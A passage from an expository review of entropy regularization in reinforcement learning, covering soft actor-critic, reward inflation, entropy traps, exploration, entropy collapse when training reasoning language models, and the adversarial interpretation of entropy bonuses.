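All three agents act identically inside each room. In the last room, for example, each presses the paying button 88% of the time. But they value the extra button differently. The agent with the entropy reward prefers the room that has it. The agent with only the entropy cost prefers the room without it, because it expects to press the wrong button 12% of the time. The agent with κ = 1 has an even stronger preference against the extra button, because it also counts the penalty for moving away from an even split.

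The entropy reward is therefore the part of the objective closest to a lasting value for having options. Engineers who wanted agents to have this value would have reason to keep the entropy reward even when it lowered the return, but those who wanted only the practical benefits of randomness could drop it whenever the entropy cost alone provided them.

### Reward inflation

Yu and colleagues tested this in 2022, starting with a task small enough to work out by hand. The agent starts at the left end of a chain of five nodes and can move left or right. It loses 0.05 reward per step until it reaches the right end, where the episode ends. The best policy is to move right at every step.

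The agent acts by picking a number between −1 and 1, and it moves right only if the number is at least 0.8. A uniform choice over this range has entropy ln 2, or about 0.69. With α = 0.2, each random step adds a bonus of about 0.14, so the agent gains about 0.09 per step after the 0.05 step penalty. Reaching the end would stop these gains, so the agent learns to avoid it. In the experiment, SAC with a fixed α made almost no progress. With automatic tuning of α, it eventually reached the end every time, but it learned more slowly because α first had to fall until the bonus was smaller than the step penalty.

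A positive entropy bonus raises the reward of every step before the episode ends and adds nothing afterwards, so it gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode. Yu and colleagues call this effect reward inflation. Adding a constant to every reward makes no difference in a single decision, but it matters a great deal when the agent can control how long the episode lasts. With continuous actions, entropy can also be negative, which gives the agent a reason to end the episode too early.

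They compared standard SAC with two variants. SACLite drops the entropy reward and keeps the entropy cost. SACZero keeps the entropy reward but subtracts its running average, so that an average step earns no bonus. Both variants learned the chain task well. When the researchers changed the task so that reaching the right end no longer ended the episode, all three methods did equally well, as the explanation predicts.

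The same thing happened in a more realistic task. A simulated two-legged robot earns up to 300 points for walking to a distant goal and loses 100 if it falls, which ends the episode. Soon after a million steps of training, the SAC robot began doing the splits. It sat still on the ground collecting entropy bonuses, and most episodes ran to the time limit of 1,600 steps. The penalty for falling also gives a robot a reason to sit still, but SACLite and SACZero had the same penalty and quickly abandoned the behavior. By two million steps, automatic tuning had made α so small that the bonus was worth very little, but the SAC robot was still doing the splits it had learned from the bonus.

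In a wider comparison on 26 simulated control tasks, including the walking robot again, SACLite generally matched or beat SAC. On four standard locomotion tasks, the learning curves were very close. On eight tasks from a DeepMind collection, SACLite did much better on three and about the same on the rest. It was also much better at pushing a box and at picking one up with a robot arm. Those episodes never end early, so reward inflation cannot explain the gap.

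Yu and colleagues suggest two other causes. As automatic tuning changes α, the critic's learning targets keep changing. The bonus may also distract the agent from the task by making some situations look better than others. SACZero fixes only the changing average. It matched SACLite at pushing, which points to the changing values, but did worse at sliding a puck and picking up a box, which points to distraction.

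"Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?" claims that the entropy reward has a hidden drawback, and that most of the benefits people attribute to the full entropy objective come from the entropy cost. It doesn't conclude that the full objective is unnecessary. It offers no theoretical explanation for the second claim, and its experiments covered only tasks that SAC could already approach with reasonable success.

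### Later tests

The strongest later support comes from *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani, 2025), which investigates why SAC works well for robots but does badly on Atari games, where the agent picks from a short list of moves. Removing entropy from the critic, while keeping it in the actor and leaving the automatic tuning of α unchanged, substantially improved performance over 20 games with five runs each. The benefit persisted on 20 other console games with much longer lists of moves.

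However, the entropy reward did not always hurt performance. When Asad and colleagues used a fixed α, tuned separately for each game, the agent could do well with or without entropy in the critic. This suggests that the main problem on Atari is combining the entropy reward with automatic tuning. The result does not show whether the tuning hurts by moving the critic's targets or by setting α too high.

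Asad and colleagues also prove that if the critic leaves out entropy, the agent is guaranteed only to get within a certain distance of the best policy for the full entropy objective, and that this distance grows with α. In the corridor example, the robot whose critic leaves out entropy scores 1.20 on the full objective, below the best possible 1.43, but it collects a reward of 0.88 instead of 0.42. Asad and colleagues recommend leaving entropy out of the critic because the game scores are higher, though someone who valued future entropy for itself would consider that a mistake.

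*Mind Your Entropy* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, keeps future entropy. It trains one critic for reward and a separate critic for entropy, so changes in α no longer disturb either set of values. It also sets a target for total entropy over the run instead of for each step. On a simulated humanoid, the method reached an average return of 12,542, compared with 10,829 for the algorithm it builds on and 9,336 for SAC.

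These results show that counting future entropy is compatible with high returns, but they don't show that the agent benefits from seeking it. The new method differs from its predecessor in several ways, including a much lower entropy target for the humanoid, which Zhan and colleagues chose because random movements make it fall over. Their analysis also implies that the upper limit on return rises as the entropy target falls. They treat future entropy as something to keep under control, and they measure success by return.

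Practice remains divided. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still presents the version with entropy in the critic as standard SAC. *Entropy Regularizing Activation* (2025) keeps entropy as a constraint on the policy and leaves the reward objective unchanged, on the grounds that adding entropy to the objective can worsen performance.

### Entropy traps

An agent that solves the soft Bellman equations perfectly can end up with a bad policy, even without reward inflation or changing targets. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows this with a two-decision problem. At each decision, the agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative first number leads to a good state, and a positive one leads to a bad state. In the good state, the agent receives 1 if its second number is between −0.1 and 0.1, and −20 otherwise. In the bad state,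 it always receives −1.

An agent that maximizes only reward goes to the good state and picks a number near zero. With α = 1, the agent instead prefers the bad state, where it is certain to lose, because that state has the higher soft value. In the good state, only a tenth of the range is safe and the actions with a reward of −20 contribute almost nothing, so the soft value is ln(0.2 × e), or −0.61. In the bad state, every number gives the same reward, so the soft value is ln(2 × e^(−1)), or −0.31. After discounting by 0.99, the values are −0.603 for the good state and −0.304 for the bad state.

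The bad state is like the room with ten worthless buttons. It has ten times as much room for acceptable actions as the good state, which is worth α ln 10, or 2.30 at α = 1. This is more than the good state's reward advantage of 2.

The agent favors the good state when 2 is greater than α ln 10, so α must be below 2/ln 10, or about 0.87. (The threshold would be 0.86 if the final rewards were discounted by one more step.) Just below the threshold, the agent still splits almost evenly between the two halves. It goes to the good state 99% of the time only when α falls to about 0.29.

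At α = 1, the exact soft policy would go to the bad state about 57% of the time. SAC did worse when Zhang and colleagues trained it on the problem. It normally draws its actions from a bell-shaped distribution, which at the start settled around the middle of the positive half, so almost every run ended with −1. The bell shape also made the good state look less attractive, because the distribution there had to be very narrow to avoid actions with a reward of −20. With the trained policies, the good state came out at −1.70 and the bad state at −0.49. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that improves a policy in small steps, found the right answer.

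Reducing α doesn't remove the danger in general. Zhang and colleagues show that for any positive α, some rewards lead the agent to make the same mistake. At α = 0.1, the agent still favors the bad state if its guaranteed reward is between 0.77 and 1, though this results in a smaller loss of reward, at most 0.23.

Their main theorem extends the idea to any decision problem with continuous actions. A designer inserts an extra state between any situation and each situation that can follow it. In the extra state, one range of actions leads to the original destination and another leads to a dead end. Widening a range raises the state's soft value without improving the best action in it, so the designer can adjust the widths and the dead-end rewards to give each extra state any soft value they choose.

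This lets a designer make the entropy-seeking agent follow any policy in the chosen situation without changing the policy that maximizes reward. If the designer does it in every situation, the best policy under the entropy objective earns no more reward than the worst policy in the original problem. The agent converges to this poor result even with adequate exploration and training.

The theorem shows that such traps can exist, but not that they are common. It also depends on continuous actions. With n actions, the loss is at most α ln n in a single decision and, by the same argument, at most α ln n/(1 − γ) over a discounted run. At γ = 0.99, the second limit is a hundred times larger than the first, but still finite. With continuous actions, a policy that must be extremely precise has an entropy far below zero, and the penalty for precision can grow without limit.

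### Traps in control tasks

To test whether this happens in practice, Zhang and colleagues compared SAC with PPO without an entropy bonus on three demanding simulations. A vehicle had to follow a curved track at high speed, a quadrotor had to follow a path by setting the speed of each of its four rotors, and a four-legged robot had to walk by controlling eight joints. PPO did better on all three. SAC learned well in a simplified version of the quadrotor task, where the agent controlled only thrust and pitch, but failed when it had to control all four rotors. Automatic tuning of α helped SAC on some of the tasks, but SAC never outperformed PPO.

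SAC and PPO differ in many ways, so these scores alone don't show that entropy is responsible. Zhang and colleagues found better evidence by training a second critic alongside the usual one, on the same data but without entropy in its targets. At one moment when the vehicle was about to leave the track, the critic without entropy gave high values only to a small range of actions, which steered back toward the track while braking. PPO had learned to do this. The usual critic gave higher values to a broad range of other actions, because the policy would still be very random after the vehicle strayed further. SAC followed these values and drove away from the track. The quadrotor showed a similar pattern, with SAC applying too little thrust to stay up.

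Zhang and colleagues also tested their explanation by building a version of SAC that uses the values without entropy wherever the two critics disagree strongly. This version steered the vehicle back to the track and lifted the quadrotor to its path. In effect, it drops the entropy reward where that reward does the most damage, and the result fits with what Yu and colleagues found by dropping it everywhere. Zhang and colleagues don't present it as a practical algorithm, because comparing the critics across all possible actions becomes unrealistic when there are many controls.

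They also found three tasks where SAC clearly beat PPO, and they attribute its success to the same distortion. In one, the agent must get around a wall to reach a goal, and it earns reward for any progress toward the goal. PPO moved up to the wall, became less random and stayed there. The entropy in SAC's values kept it from stopping there, and it found a way around. PPO also settled too early when it had to swing a two-link arm upright and balance it.

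The third task was a one-legged hopping robot. SAC moved it into a risky forward lean, although the critic without entropy assigned higher values to steadier poses at that stage of training. From there the robot could reach higher rewards, and it went on to learn the task. According to Zhang and colleagues, entropy helps when the agent's current estimates would keep it at a mediocre solution and it can try again after a mistake. Entropy does harm when only a narrow range of actions works and the agent cannot recover from a mistake.

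## Entropy as an aid to exploration and training

The simulated agent that walked up to a wall and stayed there had stopped learning too early. Researchers call this premature convergence, and preventing it is the usual reason for adding an entropy term. The term can help by making the learner try more actions, smoothing the learning problem, or speeding up convergence. These effects are easy to confuse because they all lead to better scores.

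### How a learner locks onto an early favorite

A policy-gradient learner keeps a number called a logit for each action and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula. After each trial, it raises the logit of the action it took if the reward beat its current average, and lowers it if the reward fell short. Suppose the lunch program starts with an even split among curry (rated 8), soup (7) and salad (5), so its average is 6.67. If it happens to order soup for the first few days, soup becomes more likely because 7 beats the average. The program then orders soup more often, which raises soup's logit further and makes curry less likely. Curry would still beat the average, but if its probability falls to 1%, the program orders it only about once in 100 lunches. The soup orders in between barely change the logits, because soup's rating is now close to the average.

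Averaged over many trials, an action's logit changes at each step by a learning rate times p(a) × (r(a) − average reward). The factor p(a) makes the logit of an unlikely action change slowly, even if that action pays best. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give an example with three actions that pay 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A learner that starts with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% is close to the best policy after 100 steps, but one that starts with 1%, 5% and 94% needs more than 7,000 steps to escape from the second-best action.

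At the second starting point, both good actions beat the average of 0.149, but the second action's logit rises more than four times as fast because the learner takes that action five times as often. Once the second action dominates, the average is close to 0.9. The best action's logit then rises very slowly, because its advantage is only 0.1 and is multiplied by a tiny probability. Mei and colleagues used exact averages, so luck plays no part in this example. A learner that relies on samples may also go a long time without trying the best action at all.

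An entropy term replaces each reward r(a) in the calculation with r(a) − α ln p(a), which gives rarer actions a larger bonus. Suppose the second action has reached 99% and the other two have 0.5% each. Without the term, the best action beats the average by 0.10. With α = 0.1, it gets a bonus of 0.53 and beats the average by 0.63, so its logit rises about six times as fast. The worst action gets the same bonus but still falls below the average.

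The learner can calculate this bonus from its own probabilities, so it can make an action more likely without having tried that action recently. The bonus slows the lock-in and speeds the escape, but escape still takes time because the factor p(a) remains.

### Smoother problems and faster convergence

An entropy term can help a learner in ways other than making it gather more varied experience. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, using a five-by-five grid with a large reward in one corner and a smaller one in another. They calculated each update exactly from the rules of the grid, so the learner had nothing to discover. About 25% of random starting points still led to the smaller reward. When they added an entropy term and reduced its strength during training, none did.

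A learner that improves by small steps can detect only how small changes to its policy affect its expected return. Near the policy that always heads for the smaller reward, such changes barely affect the return, and the policies between it and the better one are worse. Adding entropy to the objective means that many small changes from this policy count as improvements. Randomness also makes the expected return vary more smoothly because it averages over many actions, which can turn an abrupt drop into a gradual one.

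In three simulated robot tasks, Ahmed and colleagues controlled the randomness directly by setting the spread of the robot's movements. On two of them, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, the more random policies ended with average rewards 2 to 8 times those of the least random one. The best learning rate on these two tasks was also ten times larger at the highest spread than at the lowest, which suggests a smoother optimization landscape. On the third task, a running robot called HalfCheetah, all the policies finished with similar rewards and the landscape hardly changed. They concluded that the benefit depends on the environment, though they ran only five trials per setting.

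Mei and colleagues proved that without an entropy term, the lost reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, and that this type of learner cannot converge faster. Getting ten times closer to the best policy therefore takes about ten times as many steps. With the term, the gap shrinks exponentially, so each further tenfold improvement takes about the same number of extra steps.

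However, the two learners converge to different policies. The second approaches the softmax policy, which still takes worse actions some of the time, so with a fixed α it never reaches the highest reward. Exponential convergence can also be slow. The guaranteed rate depends on the probability of the least likely action, and in the three-action example with α = 0.1, the guaranteed reduction in the gap is at best a factor of 2.7 about every 5,500 steps.

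Mei and colleagues suggest using the entropy term until the best action is also the most likely one, and then switching it off. The learner then returns to the 1/t rate, but a bad starting point no longer slows it. They also considered lowering α gradually, but left the general theory of that method open. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) has since extended the exponential result to problems with continuous states and actions, for a simple class of policies and under some conditions on the values. This result is also for the objective with entropy included.

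### Why random actions may not reach new places

An agent can vary its actions more and still explore less of its environment. Suppose an agent starts at the left end of a corridor, with a reward 50 steps to the right. At each step it can move left or right, and moving left at the left end leaves it where it is. An agent that picks each direction with equal probability has the highest possible entropy, but it keeps retracing its steps and needs 2,550 steps on average to reach the reward. If each run ends after 100 steps, it succeeds in fewer than one run in a million. An agent that always moves right has zero entropy and reaches the reward in 50 steps.

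Increasing α cannot help, because the agent's choices are already as random as they can be. Counting future entropy doesn't help either, because every position offers the same two moves. The problem is worse if any wrong move sends the agent back to the start. An agent moving at random then needs about two million steps on average to reach a reward 20 steps away.

A designer might instead give the agent a bonus that favors new states, such as 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has entered the state, including the current visit. The bonus is then 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. In the corridor, the next unvisited position always has the largest bonus, so an agent that plans ahead keeps moving right.

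An entropy bonus does not account for how much the agent has learned about each action. If two actions have the same estimated value, the best policy gives them equal probability even if the agent has tried one 10,000 times and the other never. Mei and colleagues write that entropy encourages exploration but does not solve the exploration problem, because it ignores what the agent is still uncertain about. They see its main benefit as making optimization easier.

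Novelty bonuses are hard to design for large environments because almost every state is new in some detail, and the designer has to decide which differences count.

### Entropy collapse in reasoning models

Premature convergence has become a central concern in training language models to reason. Developers give a model mathematics or coding problems, have it generate several answers to each, and reward the answers that pass an automatic check. The model generates each answer one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, using its own probabilities to pick each token, so those probabilities determine which solutions it can learn from.

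In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 open models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. In every run, the average entropy per token fell sharply and then drifted toward zero. The first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the lost entropy and 76% of the improvement in scores, and the first 800 steps accounted for over 93% of the improvement.

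Cui and colleagues found that a simple curve fits these runs:

R = b − a exp(H).

R is the score on test problems, H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are constants fitted to the particular model and training data. Because H cannot fall below zero, the curve implies a maximum score of b − a. For one family of models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted scores over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point.

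Entropy declines for the same reason the lunch program came to favor soup. Cui and colleagues show that entropy falls when the model's likely choices also earn above-average rewards, and rises when its unlikely choices do. A pretrained model is often right when it gives an answer high probability, so rewarding correct answers mostly strengthens what it already favored. Some of this loss reflects learning, since a model that has learned the right answer gives less probability to the others.

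Cui and colleagues' remedy for entropy collapse lets a model gain accuracy without the loss of entropy that the curve seems to require. They found that a few tokens cause most of the collapse. On their measure of how strongly a token's probability and reward push entropy down, the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65 in one model, while the average for all tokens was 0.003. One of their methods, Clip-Cov, skips the updates for some of these tokens, and the other, KL-Cov, penalizes large changes to them.

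Once entropy had leveled off in the ordinary run, it was still more than ten times higher with KL-Cov. Scores were also higher, with the 32-billion-parameter model averaging 52.2% across seven tests, compared with 45.8% under the standard method. On the original curve, higher entropy goes with a lower score. The curve therefore describes training without intervention, and does not show how much accuracy a model must give up to stay varied.

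Later work casts doubt on entropy as a guide to performance. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compares two runs that differed in how many answers the model learned from at each step. It reports nearly identical entropy throughout, but much better scores for the run with more answers. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several training methods and finds that their entropy levels don't predict their ranking. One method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the larger of the two models trained with it still solved 71% of the problems on a standard mathematics test. In another run, which used Clip-Cov, the score on the same test fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps.

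Entropy per token measures uncertainty about the next word, so it can be high even when a model uses the same approach every time and varies only the wording. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives an example in which entropy over solution strategies fell from 2.77 to 2.14 while entropy per token rose from 6.85 to 7.27. Most training runs record only entropy per token, although exploration depends mainly on entropy over strategies.

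### When a bonus on every token fails

The most obvious remedy is to add an ordinary entropy bonus at every token. Cui and colleagues tried four strengths. The bonus had little effect at 0.0001 and 0.001, and it made entropy explode at 0.01. At 0.005, entropy was stable, but the model did no better than the alternatives. A KL penalty toward the original model also kept entropy stable but lowered the scores.

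Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, used a different model and training set, and an entropy term with a strength of 0.005 made entropy explode by step 40. The model was giving almost equal probability to every token in its vocabulary, and its answers had become meaningless strings of tokens.

The formula for entropy makes a bonus based on it likely to encourage nonsense. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is certain of the next one. Moving 1% of the probability to one sensible alternative adds 0.06 units of entropy. Spreading that 1% evenly over the whole vocabulary adds 0.17, so the bonus is about three times as large for nonsense. With a 1% chance of nonsense at each token, only about one in 23,000 answers of 1,000 tokens would contain none. Each stray token also makes the following ones harder to predict, and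 Jiang and colleagues suggest that this sets off a chain reaction.

Their alternative, SIREN, first restricts the bonus to the most probable tokens, much like Shen's remedy. It then applies the bonus only at the points in an answer where the model is most uncertain, which are often words that determine how the argument continues. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) likewise finds high entropy at words such as "because" and "however", and when a model checks or corrects its own work.

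Instead of maximizing entropy, SIREN also penalizes moving it away from its starting level in either direction. On five mathematics tests, SIREN averaged 46.1% correct on a single attempt. The ordinary bonus, at a strength that avoided the explosion, averaged 44.5%, barely better than the 44.2% with no bonus.

Targeting individual tokens has become popular, but it doesn't always work. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of several training projects, recommends Clip-Cov, one such method, over a general entropy bonus. In a comparison run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated. In another run, the model's responses got shorter even with Clip-Cov.

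### Which training methods drain entropy

The choice of learning algorithm can matter as much as the entropy bonus. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen 3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, to complete tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps that the model operates by writing code. They ran each method three times on 90 training problems and tested the trained models on 168 new tasks.

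The methods differ mainly in how they reuse experience. RLOO learns from each batch of attempts once, then collects a new batch. GRPO, a popular alternative, goes over each batch twice in several smaller updates, which amplifies the loss of entropy. To keep these updates from going too far, it stops pushing a token's probability once it has changed by 20% in either direction. That rule favors tokens that are already common, because a token at 50% can rise to 60% while one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. DAPO raises the upper limit to 28%, so rare tokens can rise further. GSPO applies its limits to whole answers instead of single tokens.

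Petrenko and colleagues also tested methods that adjust themselves to keep entropy near its starting level. ADAPO does this by moving DAPO's upper limit. REPO-R modifies GRPO to give rare correct choices more credit and penalize rare mistakes less. A third method adds an ordinary entropy bonus to GRPO and varies the bonus's strength.

| Method | Tasks completed, 8B model | Entropy change, 8B | Tasks completed, 32B model | Entropy change, 32B |
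|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46% | −64% | 67% | −57% |
| GRPO with adjustable entropy bonus | 48% | −6% | 71% | +27% |
| REPO-R | 49% | −9% | 73% | +7% |
| DAPO | 51% | +40% | 73% | +298% |
| ADAPO | 53% | −2% | 78% | +102% |
| GSPO | 56% | +2% | 69% | −14% |
| RLOO | 53% | +4% | 77% | −36% |

Every other method in the table kept more entropy than GRPO and completed more tasks, but entropy and task completion were only loosely related. With the smaller model, LOOP, a close relative of GRPO, lost less entropy than GRPO (53%) but still completed only 40% of the tasks. With the larger model, RLOO lost over a third of its entropy and came within a point of the best score, while DAPO's entropy nearly quadrupled without putting it ahead. Petrenko and colleagues argue that entropy throughout training matters more than its final level, since low entropy does little harm once the model has finished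 exploring.

The paper's clearest evidence that entropy keeps a model able to learn comes from training the 8-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and then on AppWorld, and also in the reverse order. Models first trained with GRPO did poorly on the second subject because they had lost the ability to explore, while those first trained with DAPO or REPO-R kept learning.

The pattern was weaker for mathematics alone. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition, the larger model scored 51% with GRPO and 43% with DAPO, which had raised its entropy more than sixfold. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that the Qwen 3 models had already been trained heavily for such problems, which would leave little to discover. The older Qwen 2.5 lost entropy quickly with RLOO but not with LOOP, so the starting model matters too.

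Rounding caused some of the collapse. Common training software rounds probabilities in a way that makes increases look slightly larger than they are, so rare tokens reach the upper limit too soon. This changed the outcome for fewer than 0.1% of tokens, but when Petrenko and colleagues corrected the rounding and switched to a more precise number format, DAPO's entropy on the smaller model rose rapidly instead of collapsing.

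The adjustable methods use a controller to regulate entropy. When entropy rises above its starting level, the controller weakens the bonus and can eventually turn it into a penalty, whether or not the excess has hurt the score. A designer who valued randomness for its own sake would have no reason to penalize an excess that did no harm.

### Objections to the customary motives

In their 2019 paper, Eysenbach and Levine question the usual reasons for adding entropy. They point out that ordinary reinforcement learning can also produce random policies, so a designer who wants the learner to try different actions doesn't need to change the objective. This is true at the start of training, but the newer experiments show that the randomness often disappears while the model still has much to learn. An algorithm such as RLOO can sometimes preserve it without an entropy bonus.

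Another motive comes from probability theory. Researchers can treat "the agent succeeded" as an event whose probability rises exponentially with reward, and look for the policy that makes success most likely. Eysenbach and Levine object that this favors gambling. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0 or 2 with equal chance. Their expected rewards are equal, but the average of exp(reward) is 2.7 for the first and 4.2 for the second, so the agent prefers the gamble. Researchers avoid this by maximizing a lower bound on the probability of success, which gives the familiar objective of reward plus entropy. Eysenbach and Levine argue that if the bound works better than the probability it approximates, that probability was likely the wrong objective.

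Reducing α during training largely answers Eysenbach and Levine's objection that a smoother problem is still the wrong problem to solve, because the learner uses the smoother problem to reach a good region and then finishes on the original one. Ahmed and colleagues did this on the grid. The objection remains strong against a fixed α, which permanently biases the learner toward randomness.

Researchers using methods other than soft actor-critic also train a random policy and then test a deterministic one, as Eysenbach and Levine noticed. Ahmed and colleagues turned off the randomness when testing their robots, explaining that they relied on it only for exploration and that the deterministic version performs better. Cui and colleagues let their models sample freely during training, but on four of their seven tests each model always chose its most likely next token. On the other three, they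 reduced the randomness by sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which turns a 70/30 choice into roughly 80/20.

Removing the randomness before testing fits the view that it is a temporary aid to training. This doesn't show that entropy was useless, since the deterministic policy may be good because of the random one that came before it. But it is hard to reconcile with the literal reading of the objective, in which a policy's entropy is part of what makes it good.

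The best reply is that some systems keep sampling after training. Chatbots commonly sample their responses, and many reasoning tests allow several attempts at each problem. For example, Jiang and colleagues also scored each model by its most common answer over 8 or 32 attempts. SIREN's lead over the ordinary entropy bonus was 5.4 percentage points on this measure, compared with 1.6 points for a single attempt. Taking the most common answer works when the correct answer recurs and the wrong answers vary, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gains nothing from it.

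In systems like these, the designers want randomness after training too. But a majority vote keeps a single answer, so the variety matters only because it makes that answer more likely to be right. Sampling after training also doesn't require an entropy term, since a model trained without one can still sample from whatever probabilities it has left.

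## Entropy as protection against uncertain or hostile rewards

A designer may also want a policy to stay random after training because the reward itself could be wrong. Uncertainty alone does not justify this randomness. Suppose curry is equally likely to deserve a rating of 10 or 6, while soup certainly deserves 7. Curry averages 8, so always ordering curry gives the highest expected reward, and ordering soup some of the time lowers it.

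In 2019, Eysenbach and Levine proved that maximizing reward plus entropy can give the best policy in two situations. In one, the agent has to keep trying until it meets a goal it cannot see. In the other, an adversary chooses the reward after learning the agent's policy.

### Searching for a hidden goal

Suppose someone hides a cookie in one of two jars. An agent opens one jar per round until it finds the cookie, and it uses the same probabilities in every round. Let p(i) be the chance that the cookie is in jar i, and π(i) the probability that the agent opens jar i. If the cookie is in jar i, each round succeeds with probability π(i), so the search takes 1/π(i) rounds on average. Averaging over the possible hiding places gives

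expected tries = Σ p(i)/π(i).

To find the best policy, add a Lagrange multiplier μ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each π(i) to zero:

−p(i)/π(i)² + μ = 0.

Each π(i) is therefore proportional to the square root of p(i), and the expected number of tries is (Σ √p(i))². This policy tries unlikely jars more often than their probabilities would suggest, because the search takes very long if the cookie is in a jar that is rarely tried.

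If the chances are 0.8 and 0.2, their square roots are in the ratio 2 to 1, so the agent should open the likelier jar two-thirds of the time.

| Searcher | How it chooses | Average tries |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed on one jar | Always the likelier jar | 1 if the cookie is there, otherwise it never succeeds |
| Even split | Each jar half the time | 2.0 |
| Probability matching | Likelier jar 80% of the time | 2.0 |
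| Square-root rule | Likelier jar 67% of the time | 1.8 |
| With memory | Likelier jar first, then the other | 1.2 |

Matching the probabilities does no better than ignoring them. With n jars, both policies need n tries on average, whatever the chances are.

An entropy term produces the square-root rule if the reward for opening jar i is ½ ln p(i) and α = 1. The two rewards are then −0.11 and −0.80, a difference of ln 2, so the softmax policy has odds of 2 to 1. Eysenbach and Levine extend the result to goals that take several steps to reach, provided some policy can produce the required probabilities over complete runs. In their simulations of ten problems with five options each, the entropy method converged to the minimum expected number of tries.

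That reward is half the logarithm of a belief about where the goal lies, and designers rarely write rewards this way. The proof also works in reverse, from any reward to a search problem that the same policy would solve. The lunch program with α = 1 orders curry 71% of the time. Its policy would be ideal for a forgetful searcher who believed that exactly one dish was acceptable, with probabilities of 88% for curry, 12% for soup and 0.2% for salad. But ratings of 8, 7 and 5 are not beliefs about which dish is acceptable. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their proof does not show how to obtain the reward, and conclude only that the entropy method always solves some problem of this kind.

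### The searcher's missing memory

The last row of the table is a more serious problem for the argument. A searcher who remembers that the first jar was empty opens the other one next and never randomizes. This takes one try with probability 0.8 and two with probability 0.2, or 1.2 on average. With 100 equally likely jars, memory cuts the average from 100 tries to 50.5.

One of the paper's main examples is a doctor who tries different treatments until the patient recovers. A real doctor keeps notes and would not choose the next drug at random with the one that had just failed still among the options. In an appendix, Eysenbach and Levine call the no-memory assumption strong but defend it for settings where a failure gives no information about the true task. In the jar problem, though, the cookie stays where it is, so a failure always gives some information. If someone moved the cookie at random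 before every round, failures would be uninformative, but the best policy would then be to open the likelier jar every time, which takes 1.25 tries on average, against 1.67 for the square-root rule.

The argument therefore applies only when the goal stays fixed and the searcher cannot learn from its failed attempts. Some machines fit this description. A trained network may keep no record of earlier runs, and a language model that samples many answers to one problem does not see its previous attempts. Randomness is a fairly poor substitute for memory in such systems.

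### An adversary who sets the reward

The second result, from Eysenbach and Levine, is that adding an entropy term amounts to playing a game against an imaginary adversary, who sees the policy's probabilities and then picks the reward from a limited set. Rock-paper-scissors is a similar game. An opponent who notices that a player always chooses rock can beat them, but can't exploit a player who picks each move at random with equal probability.

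For a single decision, the proof takes two steps. Let π be the policy and q any other distribution over the same actions. The quantity −Σ π(a) ln q(a) exceeds the entropy of π by exactly KL(π ‖ q). Since a KL divergence is never negative, and is zero when q equals π,

H(π) = min over q of −Σ π(a) ln q(a).

Multiplying by α and adding the expected reward gives

Σ π(a) r(a) + α H(π) = min over q of Σ π(a) [r(a) − α ln q(a)].

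The left side is the familiar objective. The right side is the policy's expected reward when an adversary replaces r(a) with r(a) − α ln q(a) and chooses q to do as much harm as possible. Writing u(a) for the change −α ln q(a), the adversary can choose any reward

r′(a) = r(a) + u(a), where u(a) ≥ 0 and Σ exp(−u(a)/α) = 1.

The adversary must raise the reward of every action, and it can keep one increase small only by making the others large.

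Eysenbach and Levine illustrate this with two actions that have rewards of 2 and 1, at α = 1. If the adversary adds 0.10 to the first reward, it must add 2.35 to the second. An agent that always takes the first action never receives the second increase, so the adversary can keep its reward at 2. The softmax policy takes the first action 73% of the time. Against that policy, the adversary does best by adding 0.31 to the first reward and 1.31 to the second, which makes both rewards 2.31.

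At that point the agent has no reason to prefer either action. It mixes because a more predictable policy would let the adversary choose a worse reward, and it gains nothing from the mixing itself.

### Which rewards the policy is safe against

The set of rewards this guarantee covers does not include the original reward, because the adversary must raise rewards. If the actions' rewards are in fact 2 and 1, the softmax policy gets an average of 1.73, which is below both the guaranteed 2.31 and the 2 from always taking the first action. Eysenbach and Levine note that every reward in the set is easier than the original. They were also surprised to find that a larger α makes the set smaller.

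Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, trace both oddities to the use of entropy in place of a KL penalty. With a reference policy π_ref, the adversary can choose any reward r′ that satisfies

Σ π_ref(a) exp((r(a) − r′(a))/α) ≤ 1.

Leaving the reward unchanged satisfies this condition, so the original reward is now in the set. The adversary can also lower some rewards if it raises others, and a larger α lets it make larger changes. If the reference is uniform, the best policy is the same as before and the guarantee falls by α ln n. In the two-action example, the softmax policy's worst case lowers the first action's reward from 2 to 1.62 and raises the second's from 1 to 1.62.

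| Policy | Expected reward if the original reward is right | Expected reward in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| Softmax, 73/27 | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Even split | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Here the entropy term works like insurance. The agent gives up 0.27 when the reward is right and gains 0.31 in the worst case.

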